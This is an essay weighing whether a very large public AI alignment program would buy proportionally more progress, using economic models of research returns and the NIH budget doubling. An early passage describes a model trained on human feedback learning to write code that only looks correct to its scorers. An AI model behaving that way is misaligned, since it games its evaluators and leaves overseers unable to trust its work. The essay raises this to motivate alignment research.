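# What a Very Large Public Program of AI Alignment Research Could Buy

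## The proposal and the scale of present spending

AI alignment is research on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. Since 2023, several writers have called on governments to fund it as a megaproject, as the United States funded the atomic bomb in the 1940s and the moon landings in the 1960s. A megaproject here means a single public effort that costs billions of dollars a year and aims at one stated goal. No government has funded alignment this way. Private funding for the field has grown quickly, and an obvious question is whether the results would grow along with a much larger budget.

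### What the research is, and why a government might pay for it

In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the UK AI Security Institute says alignment research aims to make AI that does what people intend, causes no harmful side effects and remains under human control. The institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, adds that methods that work on today's models may not work on more capable ones.

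One problem in alignment research arises because developers train chatbots partly on human feedback. The model writes an answer, a person scores it, and training adjusts the numbers inside the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the task is writing software, a model that has learned to write correct programs will score well, but so will one that has learned to write programs that look correct to the scorer. While the scorers catch every mistake, the two models behave alike, so nobody can tell from the scores which one training has produced. They start to behave differently once the programs are too long for anyone to check, which is also when people most want to rely on the models.

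A sociologist writing in Salon in May 2023 went further, arguing that most goals that do well on human feedback in the lab would not carry over well to a superintelligence acting in the real world. The article offers little support for "most", but the problem remains if even some goals fail this way and developers have no dependable way to rule them out.

The case for public money is that knowledge about alignment is close to a public good, something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that its producer can't easily stop anyone from using. If one company finds a training method that prevents the failure just described and publishes it, every rival can copy it for free. If the company keeps the method secret, the public still faces the risk from the rivals' systems. Either way the company gets only a small part of the benefit, so it has reason to spend less than the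 work is worth to everyone. Samuel Hammond argues more specifically in *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) that few researchers have unrestricted access to large models and fewer have the computing power to test them thoroughly, while companies are in no hurry to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on models that are easier to understand but perform worse.

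This argument applies to only part of the field. Companies have a commercial reason to work on alignment, because a chatbot that ignores its instructions sells badly and the UK government describes trust as one of the largest barriers to AI adoption. They are most likely to neglect work that won't improve the next product, such as studying failures that would appear only in much more capable systems. A public program that paid for work companies were going to do anyway would add less research than its budget suggests. Hammond sees this danger and wants existing alignment organizations to have a large say in the program's priorities, or even to run it.

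### The calls for a crash program

Hammond's plan appeared first in Politico and then, on 15 May 2023, on the website of the Foundation for American Innovation. Hammond wants the government to compel the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to cooperate in a joint venture under the Department of Energy or another civilian agency. The companies would disclose their plans in confidence and do alignment research together. They would train the riskiest models only in government-owned data centers disconnected from outside networks. Academic researchers would get large models to study, and government agencies would get a platform to train their own.

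The proposed sum is "several billion dollars", which Hammond compares with $24 billion, in 2023 dollars, for the original Manhattan Project and an upper estimate of $200 million for training GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. The main use Hammond names for the money is training models far more powerful than companies would find economical, so that officials learn years in advance what such models can do. Much of the budget would therefore go toward advancing AI capabilities, and Hammond doesn't say how much would be left for alignment research. Hammond also accepts some risk that the project would itself create the superintelligence it is meant to guard against.

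The Salon article, published three days later, proposes a "San Francisco Project", an international effort "even more ambitious than the Manhattan Project" that must do no capabilities research. It could take the form of one sealed facility with its own computers, major grants to university labs, or cash prizes, perhaps including a billion dollars for a complete solution to the alignment problem. The article mentions no other sum. A prize costs nothing until somebody wins it, but it needs judges who can recognize a solution, and there is no agreement on what a solution to alignment would look like.

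Judd Rosenblatt, who runs the technology company AE Studio, made a third call in *How Trump can make AI safe*, published in the Las Vegas Review-Journal around the time of Donald Trump's return to office. He asks for "massively increased funding" to pursue many neglected, unconventional approaches at once, but names no amount. Unlike the Salon author, he thinks the best alignment research also makes AI systems more capable, so he sees no conflict between the program and American technological leadership.

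The most detailed figures for staff, though not for money, come from *A+AI* (Byrd 2024), a paper of 6 September 2024 on the threats from AI and from algorithms generally. Byrd's crash project would make language models more reliable and easier to explain in the near term and work on watermarks and deepfake detection, with alignment as the longer and harder task. It would sit under international control and employ "many thousands, perhaps tens of thousands" of researchers. Byrd bases the staffing estimate on an appeal from Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethics. A third of the total means one safety researcher for every two others. Starting from an estimate of one for every thirty, Byrd concludes that the world needs at least fifteen times as many. But Byrd's own rough count is 500 safety researchers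 against 50,000 to 100,000 others, so the same target would require 50 to 100 times as many, or 25,000 to 50,000 people.

Kaushik and Korda object that ten thousand researchers would have ten thousand different ideas of what AI safety means. Byrd grants that there is "some truth" in this. Unlike the builders of the atomic bomb, alignment researchers would not know what they were supposed to deliver. In response, Byrd proposes starting with a small team, including philosophers, to work out what needs doing, and then expanding fast.

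These four calls share little beyond a historical comparison. None of the writers estimates how much progress the money would buy. Gibbons (2026) criticizes the comparison itself, arguing in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Hammond concedes that the analogy is imperfect and uses it mainly to draw a contrast with people who want to pause AI development. But the analogy matters for judging a budget, because it implies that enough money and urgency will produce the result.

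### Two meanings of "proportional"

The question of whether alignment progress would be proportional to spending can mean two things, and answering one does not answer the other.

In the narrower sense, progress is proportional if research output rises by the same factor as spending. Economists express this with an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by one percent. If output varies as spending raised to the power *e*, then *e* is the elasticity, and progress is proportional when *e* equals one. With an elasticity of one half, a hundredfold increase in spending yields a tenfold increase in output.

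The other meaning compares progress on alignment with progress in AI. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* quotes Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, as saying that progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough relative to the rapid pace of AI development". The UK government likewise says it wants AI safety to "keep pace" with capabilities.

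Either can be true without the other. Alignment research could respond perfectly to money and still fall behind if capabilities improved faster than the budget grew, or respond poorly and still keep up if a government spent enough. The growth rate of alignment output is roughly the elasticity times the growth rate of spending, and to keep pace it must match the growth rate of whatever alignment has to keep up with. Most of what follows concerns the first meaning, because past research programs offer evidence on the elasticity. The discussion returns to the second at the end, because it determines whether a program has done enough.

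### A ladder of scale

"Manhattan Project" sounds like a quantity of money, but it can stand for very different quantities. Some present and past efforts give a sense of the range:

- **£27 million** is the total for the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research that the UK AI Security Institute leads. GovConExec, a trade publication, gives it as more than $36.3 million.
- **Over $1 billion** is what Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, expects to commit in 2026 to technical AI safety, security and the building up of the field, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.
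- **Over $5 billion** is the federal commitment to the Genesis Mission, an American program to use AI in science, in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026).
- **$4 billion and $7 billion a year**, in 2008 dollars, are the averages for the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program in the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*.
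- **About $130 billion a year** is 0.4% of present US gross domestic product (GDP), the share that each of those two programs took in its peak year.

The Alignment Project's total is a pot for grants, not a yearly budget, and £5.6 million of it comes from OpenAI. Britain also funds related work. Transformer points to Safeguarded AI, a £59 million project at ARIA, a public research funder. The institute planned a second round of Alignment Project grants for summer 2026, but has since said on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that it is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026. It still expects to offer other academic grants.

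Coefficient Giving's billion covers much more than alignment in the strict sense, though how much more depends on who defines it. For 2024, Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, counted around $12 million in grants for technical alignment and oversight, while Coefficient Giving puts its wider portfolio for that year at $168 million. Adding the other funders in the *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest of rough estimates, brings expected giving to AI safety in 2026 to about $1.8 billion, with some money counted twice. None of these figures include what frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, spend on alignment internally.

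Genesis is included here because it shows what a government is willing to commit to an AI program. More than 15 federal agencies take part, and the White House's list of challenges includes childhood cancer, the power grid and nuclear forensics, but not alignment. The $5 billion is also not a net addition to science funding. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the money will come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, at a time when overall federal research funding is due to fall. An alignment program funded the same way would have to count the research it displaced as part of its cost.

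The top rung, 0.4% of American GDP, is about $130 billion a year. The Federal Reserve database FRED gives GDP at an annual rate of $31.1 trillion for the third quarter of 2025 (*Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Sum of Pieces, Transactions*, 2026). The Bureau of Economic Analysis then reported growth in current dollars at annual rates of 4.2% for the fourth quarter and 5.8% for the first quarter of 2026. Its *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports 8.0% for the second quarter, which brings GDP to about $32.5 trillion. Levin and Maas (2020) did the same calculation in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* and got about $80 billion.

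So one historical program can justify a request for either $4 billion or $130 billion a year. Part of the gap is the difference between an average year and a peak year, and most of the rest arises because the economy has grown much faster than prices. Adjusting for prices shows roughly what the Manhattan Project bought, while the share of GDP shows how much of its income the country was prepared to give up. Neither measure quite suits a research program, whose largest costs may be salaries, which rise with national income, and computing, which gets cheaper. Levin and Maas, writing about a state project to build human-level AI, suggest a looser test, in which a Manhattan-scale effort has ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects. Applied to Coefficient Giving's $1 billion, that test gives $10 billion to $100 billion a year.

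### What the ladder leaves open

Going from $1 billion a year to $130 billion multiplies spending by 130. If the elasticity of research output with respect to spending is one, output would rise by the same factor. If it is one half, output would rise about elevenfold, and if it is one quarter, a little more than threefold. The gain therefore depends on the returns to scale, which depend partly on the problem. Levin and Maas use the term "surface area" for how readily people can divide a problem into parts and work on them side by side. They argue that the United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on military nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still have had no bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew what the parts were. Alignment may be in a similar position, or some areas of it may be ready for large sums while others still need new ideas.

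Even when there are many ways to work on a problem, the field has a limited absorptive capacity, which is the amount it can spend in a year before extra money mostly buys higher prices, duplication or weak work. Someone has to find, judge and oversee the projects, and Coefficient Giving says its own staff time is the main limit on its impact. A government agency starting from scratch would reach that limit sooner.

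Coefficient Giving also reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. A large budget would produce a large workforce if higher pay drew many able scientists into alignment. Otherwise, the money would mainly raise the salaries of researchers already in the field, unless AI systems could do a good part of the work.

The four calls also disagree about organization. Hammond would bring the leading companies into one venture, Rosenblatt would back many unusual ideas at once, and Byrd would begin with a single small team. The wartime precedent doesn't clearly favor a single laboratory. Gross and Sampat (2022) note that people who want to copy America's wartime research usually cite the Manhattan Project and overlook the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which started and managed the broader effort. Atomic fission was one of the agency's dozens of programs.

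## Models of how research progress depends on money

A program with ten times the budget can hire ten times as many researchers only if their pay stays the same. Even then, they will produce ten times as much only if they don't repeat or obstruct each other's work. Economists have models for both problems, and together these give a rough formula for how much research extra money buys.

### From budget to progress

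Suppose a program spends its whole budget, B, on researchers. If it employs L of them and pays each one w a year, then

B = wL

To hire more people, the program has to draw them out of other careers, so w rises with L. How fast it rises depends on the supply elasticity of researchers, which is the percentage by which the number of able researchers grows when their pay rises by one percent. Call it *e*. (In the previous section *e* stood for the overall elasticity of output. From here on it means only the supply elasticity.) If the number of researchers grows as pay to the power e, then pay grows as L^(1/e). The budget is pay times researchers, so it grows as L^(1/e) × L, which is L^((1+e)/e). Solving for L gives

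L grows as B^(e/(1+e))

When e is 1, a budget ten times as large pays for about 3.2 times as many researchers at 3.2 times the wage. When e is 3, it pays for about 5.6 times as many at 1.8 times the wage. In this calculation, everybody gets the higher wage, including people who would have worked for the old one, because an employer can't easily pay recruits much more than the colleagues who train them.

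Progress per year then grows as L^k. If k is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. A k below one is the duplication penalty, which economists also call "stepping on toes": two teams run the same experiment, or the tenth team on a topic finds less left to do than the first. Putting the pieces together,

progress per year grows as B^(ke/(1+e))

The exponent is the elasticity of progress with respect to spending. With k = 0.7 it comes to 0.35 when e is 1, so a tenfold budget buys about 2.2 times the progress. When e is 3 the exponent is 0.525, and the same budget buys about 3.35 times the progress. These values of k and e are illustrations, not measurements of alignment research. Other values give the following multiples of the original yearly progress, again for a tenfold budget:

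| | e = 1 | e = 3 | Pay does not rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.2 | 1.26 | 1.41 | 1.58 |
| k = 0.4 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.51 |
| k = 0.7 | 2.24 | 3.35 | 5.01 |
| k = 1 | 3.16 | 5.62 | 10.00 |

Progress is proportional to spending only in the bottom right corner. If pay rises, proportional progress requires researchers to become more productive as their number grows: k must be 4/3 when e is 3, and 2 when e is 1.

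The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because alignment researchers also need computing power, so not all of the budget would go to salaries. An alignment program would buy too small a share of the world's chips to raise their price much, so its spending on computing would lose less to rising prices than its spending on salaries. How much this helps depends on how far computers can replace people.

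### Estimates of the duplication penalty

Most published estimates of k are well below 0.7. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) pooled results from the economic growth literature and found an average of about 0.2. The older studies listed in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) give estimates from 0.10 to 0.56, and several of them use patents to measure new ideas.

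Using 0.2 in the formula would probably be too pessimistic, though. Some of these studies measure research input in money, so their estimates already include part of the rise in pay, and the formula would count it again. Consistent with this, Sequeira and Neves found that estimates are higher when researchers measure the input as labor. Errors in measuring the input also tend to push estimates toward zero. But Sequeira and Neves also found some publication bias, which usually inflates the average.

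*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates k for the whole US economy at 1.33, with a standard error above 0.8. That is too imprecise to rule out a k of zero, which would mean that adding researchers makes no difference. The number of researchers and the level of productivity had risen together so steadily since 1948 that 67 years of data provided only about as much information on k as three independent years would.

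For Stockfish, an open-source chess program, they got a much tighter figure of 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08. But they measured input by the number of tests the project's computers completed each day, so the figure describes the returns to running more experiments, not to hiring more people. For computer vision, which is closer to alignment, their 90% range for k was 0.29 to 6.0, which is too wide to help with a budget.

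Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, report "no consensus" on the value of k. They use 1 as their baseline and 3/4 as a check. They also point out that the penalty may be worse when a field doubles within a year than when it grows gradually. A crash program would double the field that quickly, so a k of 0.7 is somewhat generous for an alignment megaproject, though the evidence is too weak to call it wrong.

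### Problems of unknown difficulty

In the models so far, progress is a quantity that a field produces every year. Solving alignment might be more like proving a theorem, where the work has little value until somebody finishes it. Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote a series of essays for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute on how to prioritize such problems.

In Cotton-Barratt's simplest model, a problem has a difficulty D. Spending less than D achieves nothing and spending D solves it, but nobody knows D even to the nearest power of ten. A reasonable way to express that ignorance is to say that D is as likely to lie between $1 billion and $10 billion as between $10 billion and $100 billion, and so on across the plausible range. If the range runs from x to y, the chance of success by the time total spending reaches z is

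log(z/x) / log(y/x)

If the range runs from $100 million to $1 trillion, figures chosen only to illustrate the arithmetic, spending $1 billion in total gives a 25% chance of success, $10 billion gives 50% and $100 billion gives 75%. Each doubling adds 7.5 percentage points, whether it costs another $1 billion or another $50 billion. Returns are therefore logarithmic, and the value of an extra dollar is roughly inversely proportional to the amount already spent.

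If a funder has spent $1 billion without finding a solution, D must be larger than $1 billion, and the remaining range covers three powers of ten instead of four. The next $9 billion then has a one in three chance of success. All of these probabilities should be lower if alignment might have no solution at any price in the range.

The model fits less well when we know something about how much a task will cost. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task with a predictable part that costs 1,000 units regardless. Spending less than 1,000 on it is useless, and the returns aren't logarithmic near that point. There may also be a slow but certain method, in which case much of the probability is concentrated at that method's cost.

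Logarithmic returns can also arise in a field with many separate problems. Suppose the field has as many problems that cost $1 million to $10 million as problems that cost $10 million to $100 million, and that hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones. Solving the easy group then brings the same benefit as solving the hard group, for a tenth of the money. Cotton-Barratt tested this on a made-up field of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, with researchers working on all of them at once. They had solved 16 problems after 200 units of effort and 58 after 1,000. The return on an extra unit had fallen to about a quarter of its earlier value, compared with a fifth under the logarithmic rule.

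He warns that the rule can break down near the beginning or end of a field, and alignment may well be near its beginning. The rule also holds only if no single result is worth far more than the others. That seems doubtful for alignment, where one dependable way of training highly capable models might be worth more than all other results combined. The single-problem model fits that situation better.

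### Whether ideas get harder to find

The duplication penalty applies to people working at the same time, but a field can also slow down over the years because earlier researchers have already found the easy ideas. The standard example is the computer chip, whose transistor count has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues calculate that keeping this up took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in the early 1970s, or eight times as much by their most conservative measure. They also found declining research productivity in crop yields and medicine. Across the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has, if anything, slowed.

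Bloom and colleagues count a constant percentage improvement as a constant flow of ideas, so their finding means that steady exponential growth takes more and more researchers. They concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title. Researchers duplicating each other's work could explain some of the decline in productivity, but if k were one half, research on chips would still have become about four times less productive.

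Other economists dispute the explanation. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) attributes much of the decline to the growth of the research workforce. The most able people went into research first, so later recruits were on average less able. This effect should fade once the workforce stops growing. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* attributes the decline to markets becoming worse at turning breakthroughs into productivity. Erdil and colleagues think economy-wide data are too weak to show that the number of researchers affected productivity at all.

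Ekerdt and Wu's explanation is the more worrying one for a crash program, because a fall in average ability that is temporary for an economy could last throughout a ten-year program that never stops hiring. The original explanation may matter less at first, because alignment is a young field and probably has easy ideas left. If alignment came to behave like chip research, a program would have to expand its research effort by about 7% a year to progress at a steady pace.

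New researchers also have more to learn before they can contribute. *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Benjamin Jones, 2009) argues that as knowledge accumulates, innovators spend longer in education, specialize more narrowly and rely more on teams. In the formula, long training makes e small in the short run. Higher pay can attract a physicist into alignment this year, but it can't produce many more machine learning PhDs for several years.

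### Arguments for returns above proportion

Some costs are the same for a small program as for a large one. Suppose the first $500 million a year goes on a secure data center and on models for the researchers to study. A budget of $1 billion leaves $500 million for research, and a budget of $10 billion leaves $9.5 billion, which is 19 times as much. With k = 0.7 and e = 3, the larger budget produces about 4.7 times as much progress, compared with 3.35 times if there were no fixed costs. The advantage is much smaller at larger scales, because going from $10 billion to $100 billion multiplies the research money by only about 10.5.

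A minimum viable scale has a similar effect. A funder with half the money needed to train a large model can't train it, so a funder just below the threshold gains a great deal from a little more money. Bloom and colleagues also mention the economist Michael Kremer's suggestion that k itself might exceed one because of network effects, which could happen if each researcher's results made the others more productive.

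Richard Nelson made a different case in 1961, using the example of a new fighter aircraft. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) sets out the numbers. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, after which test flights show whether the design is good or poor. A good design, which has a probability of 0.4, needs another $50 million and 20 months. A poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. An air force that builds one prototype and develops it regardless should expect to spend $90 million and wait 58 months. If it builds two prototypes and continues with the better one, the expected cost falls to $88 million and the expected wait to 50.8 months. The second prototype costs $10 million but saves an expected $12 million in later development, because it cuts the chance of having to develop a poor design from 60% to 36%.

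Building three or more prototypes at once shortens the wait further but costs more. Scherer notes that Nelson left out a cheaper plan, building one prototype at a time and starting another only if the last was poor. With up to three attempts, this plan costs $80.4 million on average but takes 65.7 months. So paying for parallel work mostly shortens the wait. A government might want exactly that from an alignment program, but it isn't the same as getting more research per dollar.

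*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson 1959), a RAND Corporation memorandum, recommends parallel projects when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Alignment seems to meet these conditions, since researchers can try many ideas on small models. But they often have no way to test how a method will do on more capable models, whereas the air force in Nelson's paper could use a test flight to decide which design to continue.

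### How many routes, and how independent

The Manhattan Project, which pursued several ways of making bomb fuel at once, is the usual precedent for funding rival routes. Funding more routes raises the chance that at least one works. With five independent routes that each have a 20% chance of success, that chance is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%.

Funding five independent routes instead of one raises the chance of success from 20% to 67%, which is 3.4 times the chance for five times the money. Ten routes would give 89%. When the only question is whether something works, adding independent routes always brings less than proportional gains, because some of the money goes on second and third successes that nobody needed. The case for funding more routes anyway is that a solution may be worth vastly more than a route costs.

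Adding research routes helps less when they tend to fail together. Suppose five routes all depend on one assumption, such as that methods developed on current models will carry over to much more capable ones. Suppose also that this assumption has a 50% chance of being true. Every route fails if it is false, and each has a 40% chance of working if it is true, so each has a 20% chance overall. The chance that at least one of the five works is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.6^5), or 46%. Ten such routes raise it to just under 50%, and adding more cannot raise it above 50%. If the routes always succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 20% however many there were.

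More money for similar projects can therefore raise the chance of success only so far, and one project that rests on a different assumption can be worth more than five more that take the popular approach. Scherer observes that results can be correlated when one organization runs all the trials and favors certain technical approaches. A government program with one leadership and one theory of the problem would carry this risk even if it funded hundreds of teams.

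### Steps that have to wait

Some work can't start until other work has finished. For example, researchers can't test whether a training method still works on a more capable model until someone has built that model, and they need the test results before they can design a new method to fix what went wrong. Suppose a research plan would take ten years at present staffing, and four of those years go to steps like these. Ten times as many people, with no duplication, might cut the other six years to about seven months. The plan would still take 4.6 years, making it only about 2.2 times as fast.

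This reason to start early appears in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, an essay by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. He compares the work to building a skyscraper, where each story has to wait for the one below. But Ord is less sure of this effect than of the others he discusses, because the business examples he knows of involve delays of a couple of years at most.

Ord's argument against starting early is what he calls nearsightedness. People who work on a distant risk may choose the wrong problem, or do slowly what later tools would make easy. He thinks it plausible that specific research done too early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later. Early effort is worth more when it trains people, changes a field's direction or attracts others who will do the research later.

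Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, based on a survey whose median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040. As that date gets closer, there is less to gain by waiting and less time for steps that must happen in sequence. A government that starts late can't make up for it by spending ten times as much, and it has to bid for existing researchers when it could earlier have used the money to train new ones.

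A calculation by Scherer suggests a compromise. Each trial costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, and a success pays $25,000 a year. If all the trials must happen in one year, the most profitable plan is 108 trials, with a 66% chance that at least one works. Spreading them over two years, and canceling the second batch if the first succeeds, makes it worth planning 174 trials and raises the chance to 83%. Profits rise substantially, but a third or fourth year adds little. In this model, researchers learn nothing from one trial that helps with the next. Failed experiments usually do teach them something, which would make it even more valuable to wait for the first batch's results.

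### What the models take for granted

A funder can use the formula to compare budgets, for example to estimate that a tenfold increase would make research two or three times as fast. But the formula has no term for how far away a solution is, so it can't show whether that would be fast enough. To judge that, the funder needs something like Cotton-Barratt's range of difficulties, and nobody has good grounds for choosing the upper end of that range.

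It also treats k and e as fixed, however large or sudden the increase. The growth literature mostly covers research efforts that expanded by a few percent a year, so extrapolating from it to a tenfold jump is speculative. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in these studies, because funders put more money into fields that look promising. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that this had distorted even their chess estimate, in either direction.

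Finally, progress has to be measurable. Chess programs have ratings and chips have transistor counts, but alignment has no agreed unit, so an estimate of its k would depend heavily on whether the economist measured progress by papers, test scores or something else. The supply elasticity is easier to estimate, because ordinary statistics include both pay and the number of researchers, and economists have used past jumps in government research spending to measure how much of the money went into higher wages.

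## What past surges in research budgets did

Between 1998 and 2003 the United States nearly doubled the yearly budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. After that, the budget almost stopped growing. This is one of the best cases economists have for studying what happens when a large field gets much more money quickly.

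### The NIH doubling

Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, used the doubling of the NIH budget to predict how a similar increase would affect physics and engineering. They followed NIH grants, applications, staff numbers and publications before, during and after the doubling. They had no comparable field whose budget stayed flat, so they could not tell which changes the extra money caused.

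Adjusted for consumer price inflation, NIH spending rose 76% in those five years, compared with 40% in the decade before. Adjusted for the cost of biomedical research, it rose 66%, because research costs went up about 6% more than consumer prices did. Higher prices therefore absorbed some of the new money, but much less than half.

More of it went into bigger grants. These are Freeman and Van Reenen's figures for new projects under the R01, the NIH's standard grant to a scientist who runs a laboratory:

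| | 1997 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 14,814 | 18,738 | 22,150 |
| Awards | 3,476 | 4,526 | 3,612 |
| Success rate | 23.5% | 24.2% | 16.3% |
| Average award | $217,348 | $345,426 | $359,911 |

From 1997 to 2003 the number of awards rose by 30% and their average value by 59%, before adjusting for inflation. Many principal investigators, who run the laboratories and choose the questions, used the bigger grants to hire more people, so the increase wasn't simply a higher price for the same work. The number of postdocs, who have doctorates but work on temporary contracts in someone else's laboratory, rose quickly, while the number of principal investigators barely changed. Other figures in the same paper suggest a milder imbalance, with 18% more postdocs in biology and 13% more senior faculty in the life sciences.

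After 2003 the NIH budget grew more slowly than prices, and by 2007 it was worth 6.6% less than in 2004. But applications kept rising, because the doubling had drawn in more scientists and each, less sure of winning, applied more often. By 2006 only 7.9% of new proposals succeeded at the first attempt, down from 17% in 2003, and the NIH made only 4% more new awards than it had in 1997. Scientists spent more time writing proposals and had less time to review other people's. Freeman and Van Reenen suspect that the competition also pushed them toward safe topics.

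The doubling is hard to see in the publication record. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories grew after 1999 at about the same steady rate as before. Biology and medicine took a larger share of the country's basic research budget between 1995 and 2005, but their share of its scientific articles did not rise. That comparison ends only two years after the doubling ended, before much of the work it funded could have been published.

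Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with scientists who narrowly missed one. *The Impact of Research Funding on Knowledge Creation and Dissemination* (2020) reports that they found a grant led to about one additional publication over the next five years. This probably understates the effect of funding, since scientists who narrowly miss one grant can often get another.

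Freeman and Van Reenen claim only that the data fit the idea that the NIH would have got more from the same money by spending it more evenly. They "cannot rule out" that the money bought more and better science, as most scientists think it did, because nobody knows how many papers would have appeared without it and a count of papers doesn't measure their quality. Sampat (2024), in *Doubling Down*, calls the results "mixed, at best" and adds that annual budgets put officials under pressure to spend the money quickly.

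### Why a burst costs more than a gradual rise

To explain the trouble after 2003, Freeman and Van Reenen borrow a model that economists use for investment in factories. The number of scientists at work in year t is

K_t = I_t + (1 − δ)K_{t−1}

where I is the number who start that year and δ is the share who leave. A field that is growing needs extra newcomers, but once it reaches its new size it needs only enough to replace the people who leave. So when a government stops raising a budget it closes many of the openings for young researchers, even if it cuts nothing.

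Suppose funders want to double a field of 1,000 scientists that loses 5% of them a year. If the field doubles in one year, it hires 1,050 people that year and 100 the next. If it grows by 200 a year for five years, it hires between 250 and 290 people a year before hiring drops to 100. The drop still does harm, but it leaves far fewer people trained for jobs that no longer exist.

Expansion also has what economists call adjustment costs, such as the time laboratories lose to recruiting, moving and training. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that these costs are convex, meaning that building five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as building one. Suppose the cost grows with the square of the number of scientists added in a year. Adding 1,000 in one year then costs 1,000², or a million units, while adding 200 in each of five years costs 5 × 200², or 200,000 units, a fifth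 as much.

But the gradual rise also delivers less research over the five years, supplying 3,000 extra scientist-years of work compared with 5,000 from the burst. In an endnote, Freeman and Van Reenen say that their model leaves out any benefit of early results beyond ordinary discounting. That simplification is fair for most of medicine, but poor for alignment if results lose most of their value once companies have built the systems that the research was meant to make safe.

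The same endnote gives a second exception. A sudden jump in spending is better than a gradual rise if most of the cost is a fixed sum that a funder pays once and can't recover. Buying computers is closer to that case than hiring people, so an alignment program might sensibly build its data centers at once and its staff over several years.

### How much of the money goes into pay

Most research spending pays salaries, and the number of scientists changes slowly, so Goolsbee expected government money to push up pay. He tested this in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) by comparing federal research spending with the wages of scientists and engineers in the Current Population Survey, a regular government survey of American households. Pay rose significantly with spending, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is close to defense.

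When research budgets grow, some of the extra money goes to higher wages for scientists instead of more research. Goolsbee estimates that economists who count the whole increase as research may have made research policy look 30 to 50% more effective than it is. The true effect would then be between two thirds and about three quarters of the published one.

*Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand* (Romer, 2001) cites Goolsbee's results for the defense build-up from 1980 to 1984, when federal research spending rose by 11% as a share of GDP. Goolsbee's estimates imply that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%. In the budget-to-progress formula, those numbers correspond to a supply elasticity of about 0.7 for physicists and 1.1 for aeronautical engineers. With a k of 0.7, a tenfold budget would buy between 2.0 and 2.4 times the progress.

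This is only a rough guide. The government is one of several employers of physicists, which suggests that the true elasticities are lower, but a defense build-up probably raises demand for physicists by more than 11%, which suggests that they are higher. The elasticities also describe the first few years, before higher pay has had time to attract students.

Private employers, including companies that received no federal money, had to match the higher pay. They could then afford fewer scientists, so some of the government's new research replaced research that companies would have done. An alignment program could easily have the same effect. If a researcher left a frontier lab's alignment team to join the program, the total number of alignment researchers would stay the same.

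Pay seems to have mattered less in the NIH doubling, since research costs rose only a little faster than other prices. One likely reason is that foreign-born scientists filled many of the new postdoc positions, and about half of them had trained abroad. Freeman and Van Reenen contrast this with the years after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957. In those years the extra scientists had to come mostly from within the United States, and federal spending raised salaries greatly.

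An alignment program's level of secrecy would therefore affect what it pays researchers. The National Security Agency and several defense laboratories hire only citizens for critical research. A government that ran alignment research under similar rules would recruit in something like the labor market of the 1950s and spend more of its budget bidding for the same people.

### Training new scientists or redirecting existing ones

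Romer responded to Goolsbee's finding by arguing that the government should pay to create more scientists instead of paying employers to compete for the existing ones. He thought American universities did little to increase the number of scientists. Professors graded science courses more harshly than humanities courses, and graduate departments told applicants almost nothing about what their graduates earned. When his research assistant asked 60 leading science and engineering departments about graduates' salaries, none supplied the figures.

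Paul Romer proposed giving about $1 billion a year in grants to universities that produced more science and engineering graduates, or about $10,000 per additional graduate. He also wanted to promise talented school leavers $20,000 a year for three years of graduate study if they first earned a science degree. Van Reenen (2022) points out in *Innovation and Human Capital Policy* that such policies have a second benefit, because a larger supply of researchers makes research cheaper for everybody.

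However, the first students to take up Romer's fellowships would finish about seven years after the government announced them. Van Reenen thinks the supply of researchers is not completely fixed, especially when immigrants can come, but is hard to expand quickly. Romer's approach could help a government that expects to need alignment researchers in the 2030s, but it would do very little for one that needs them next year.

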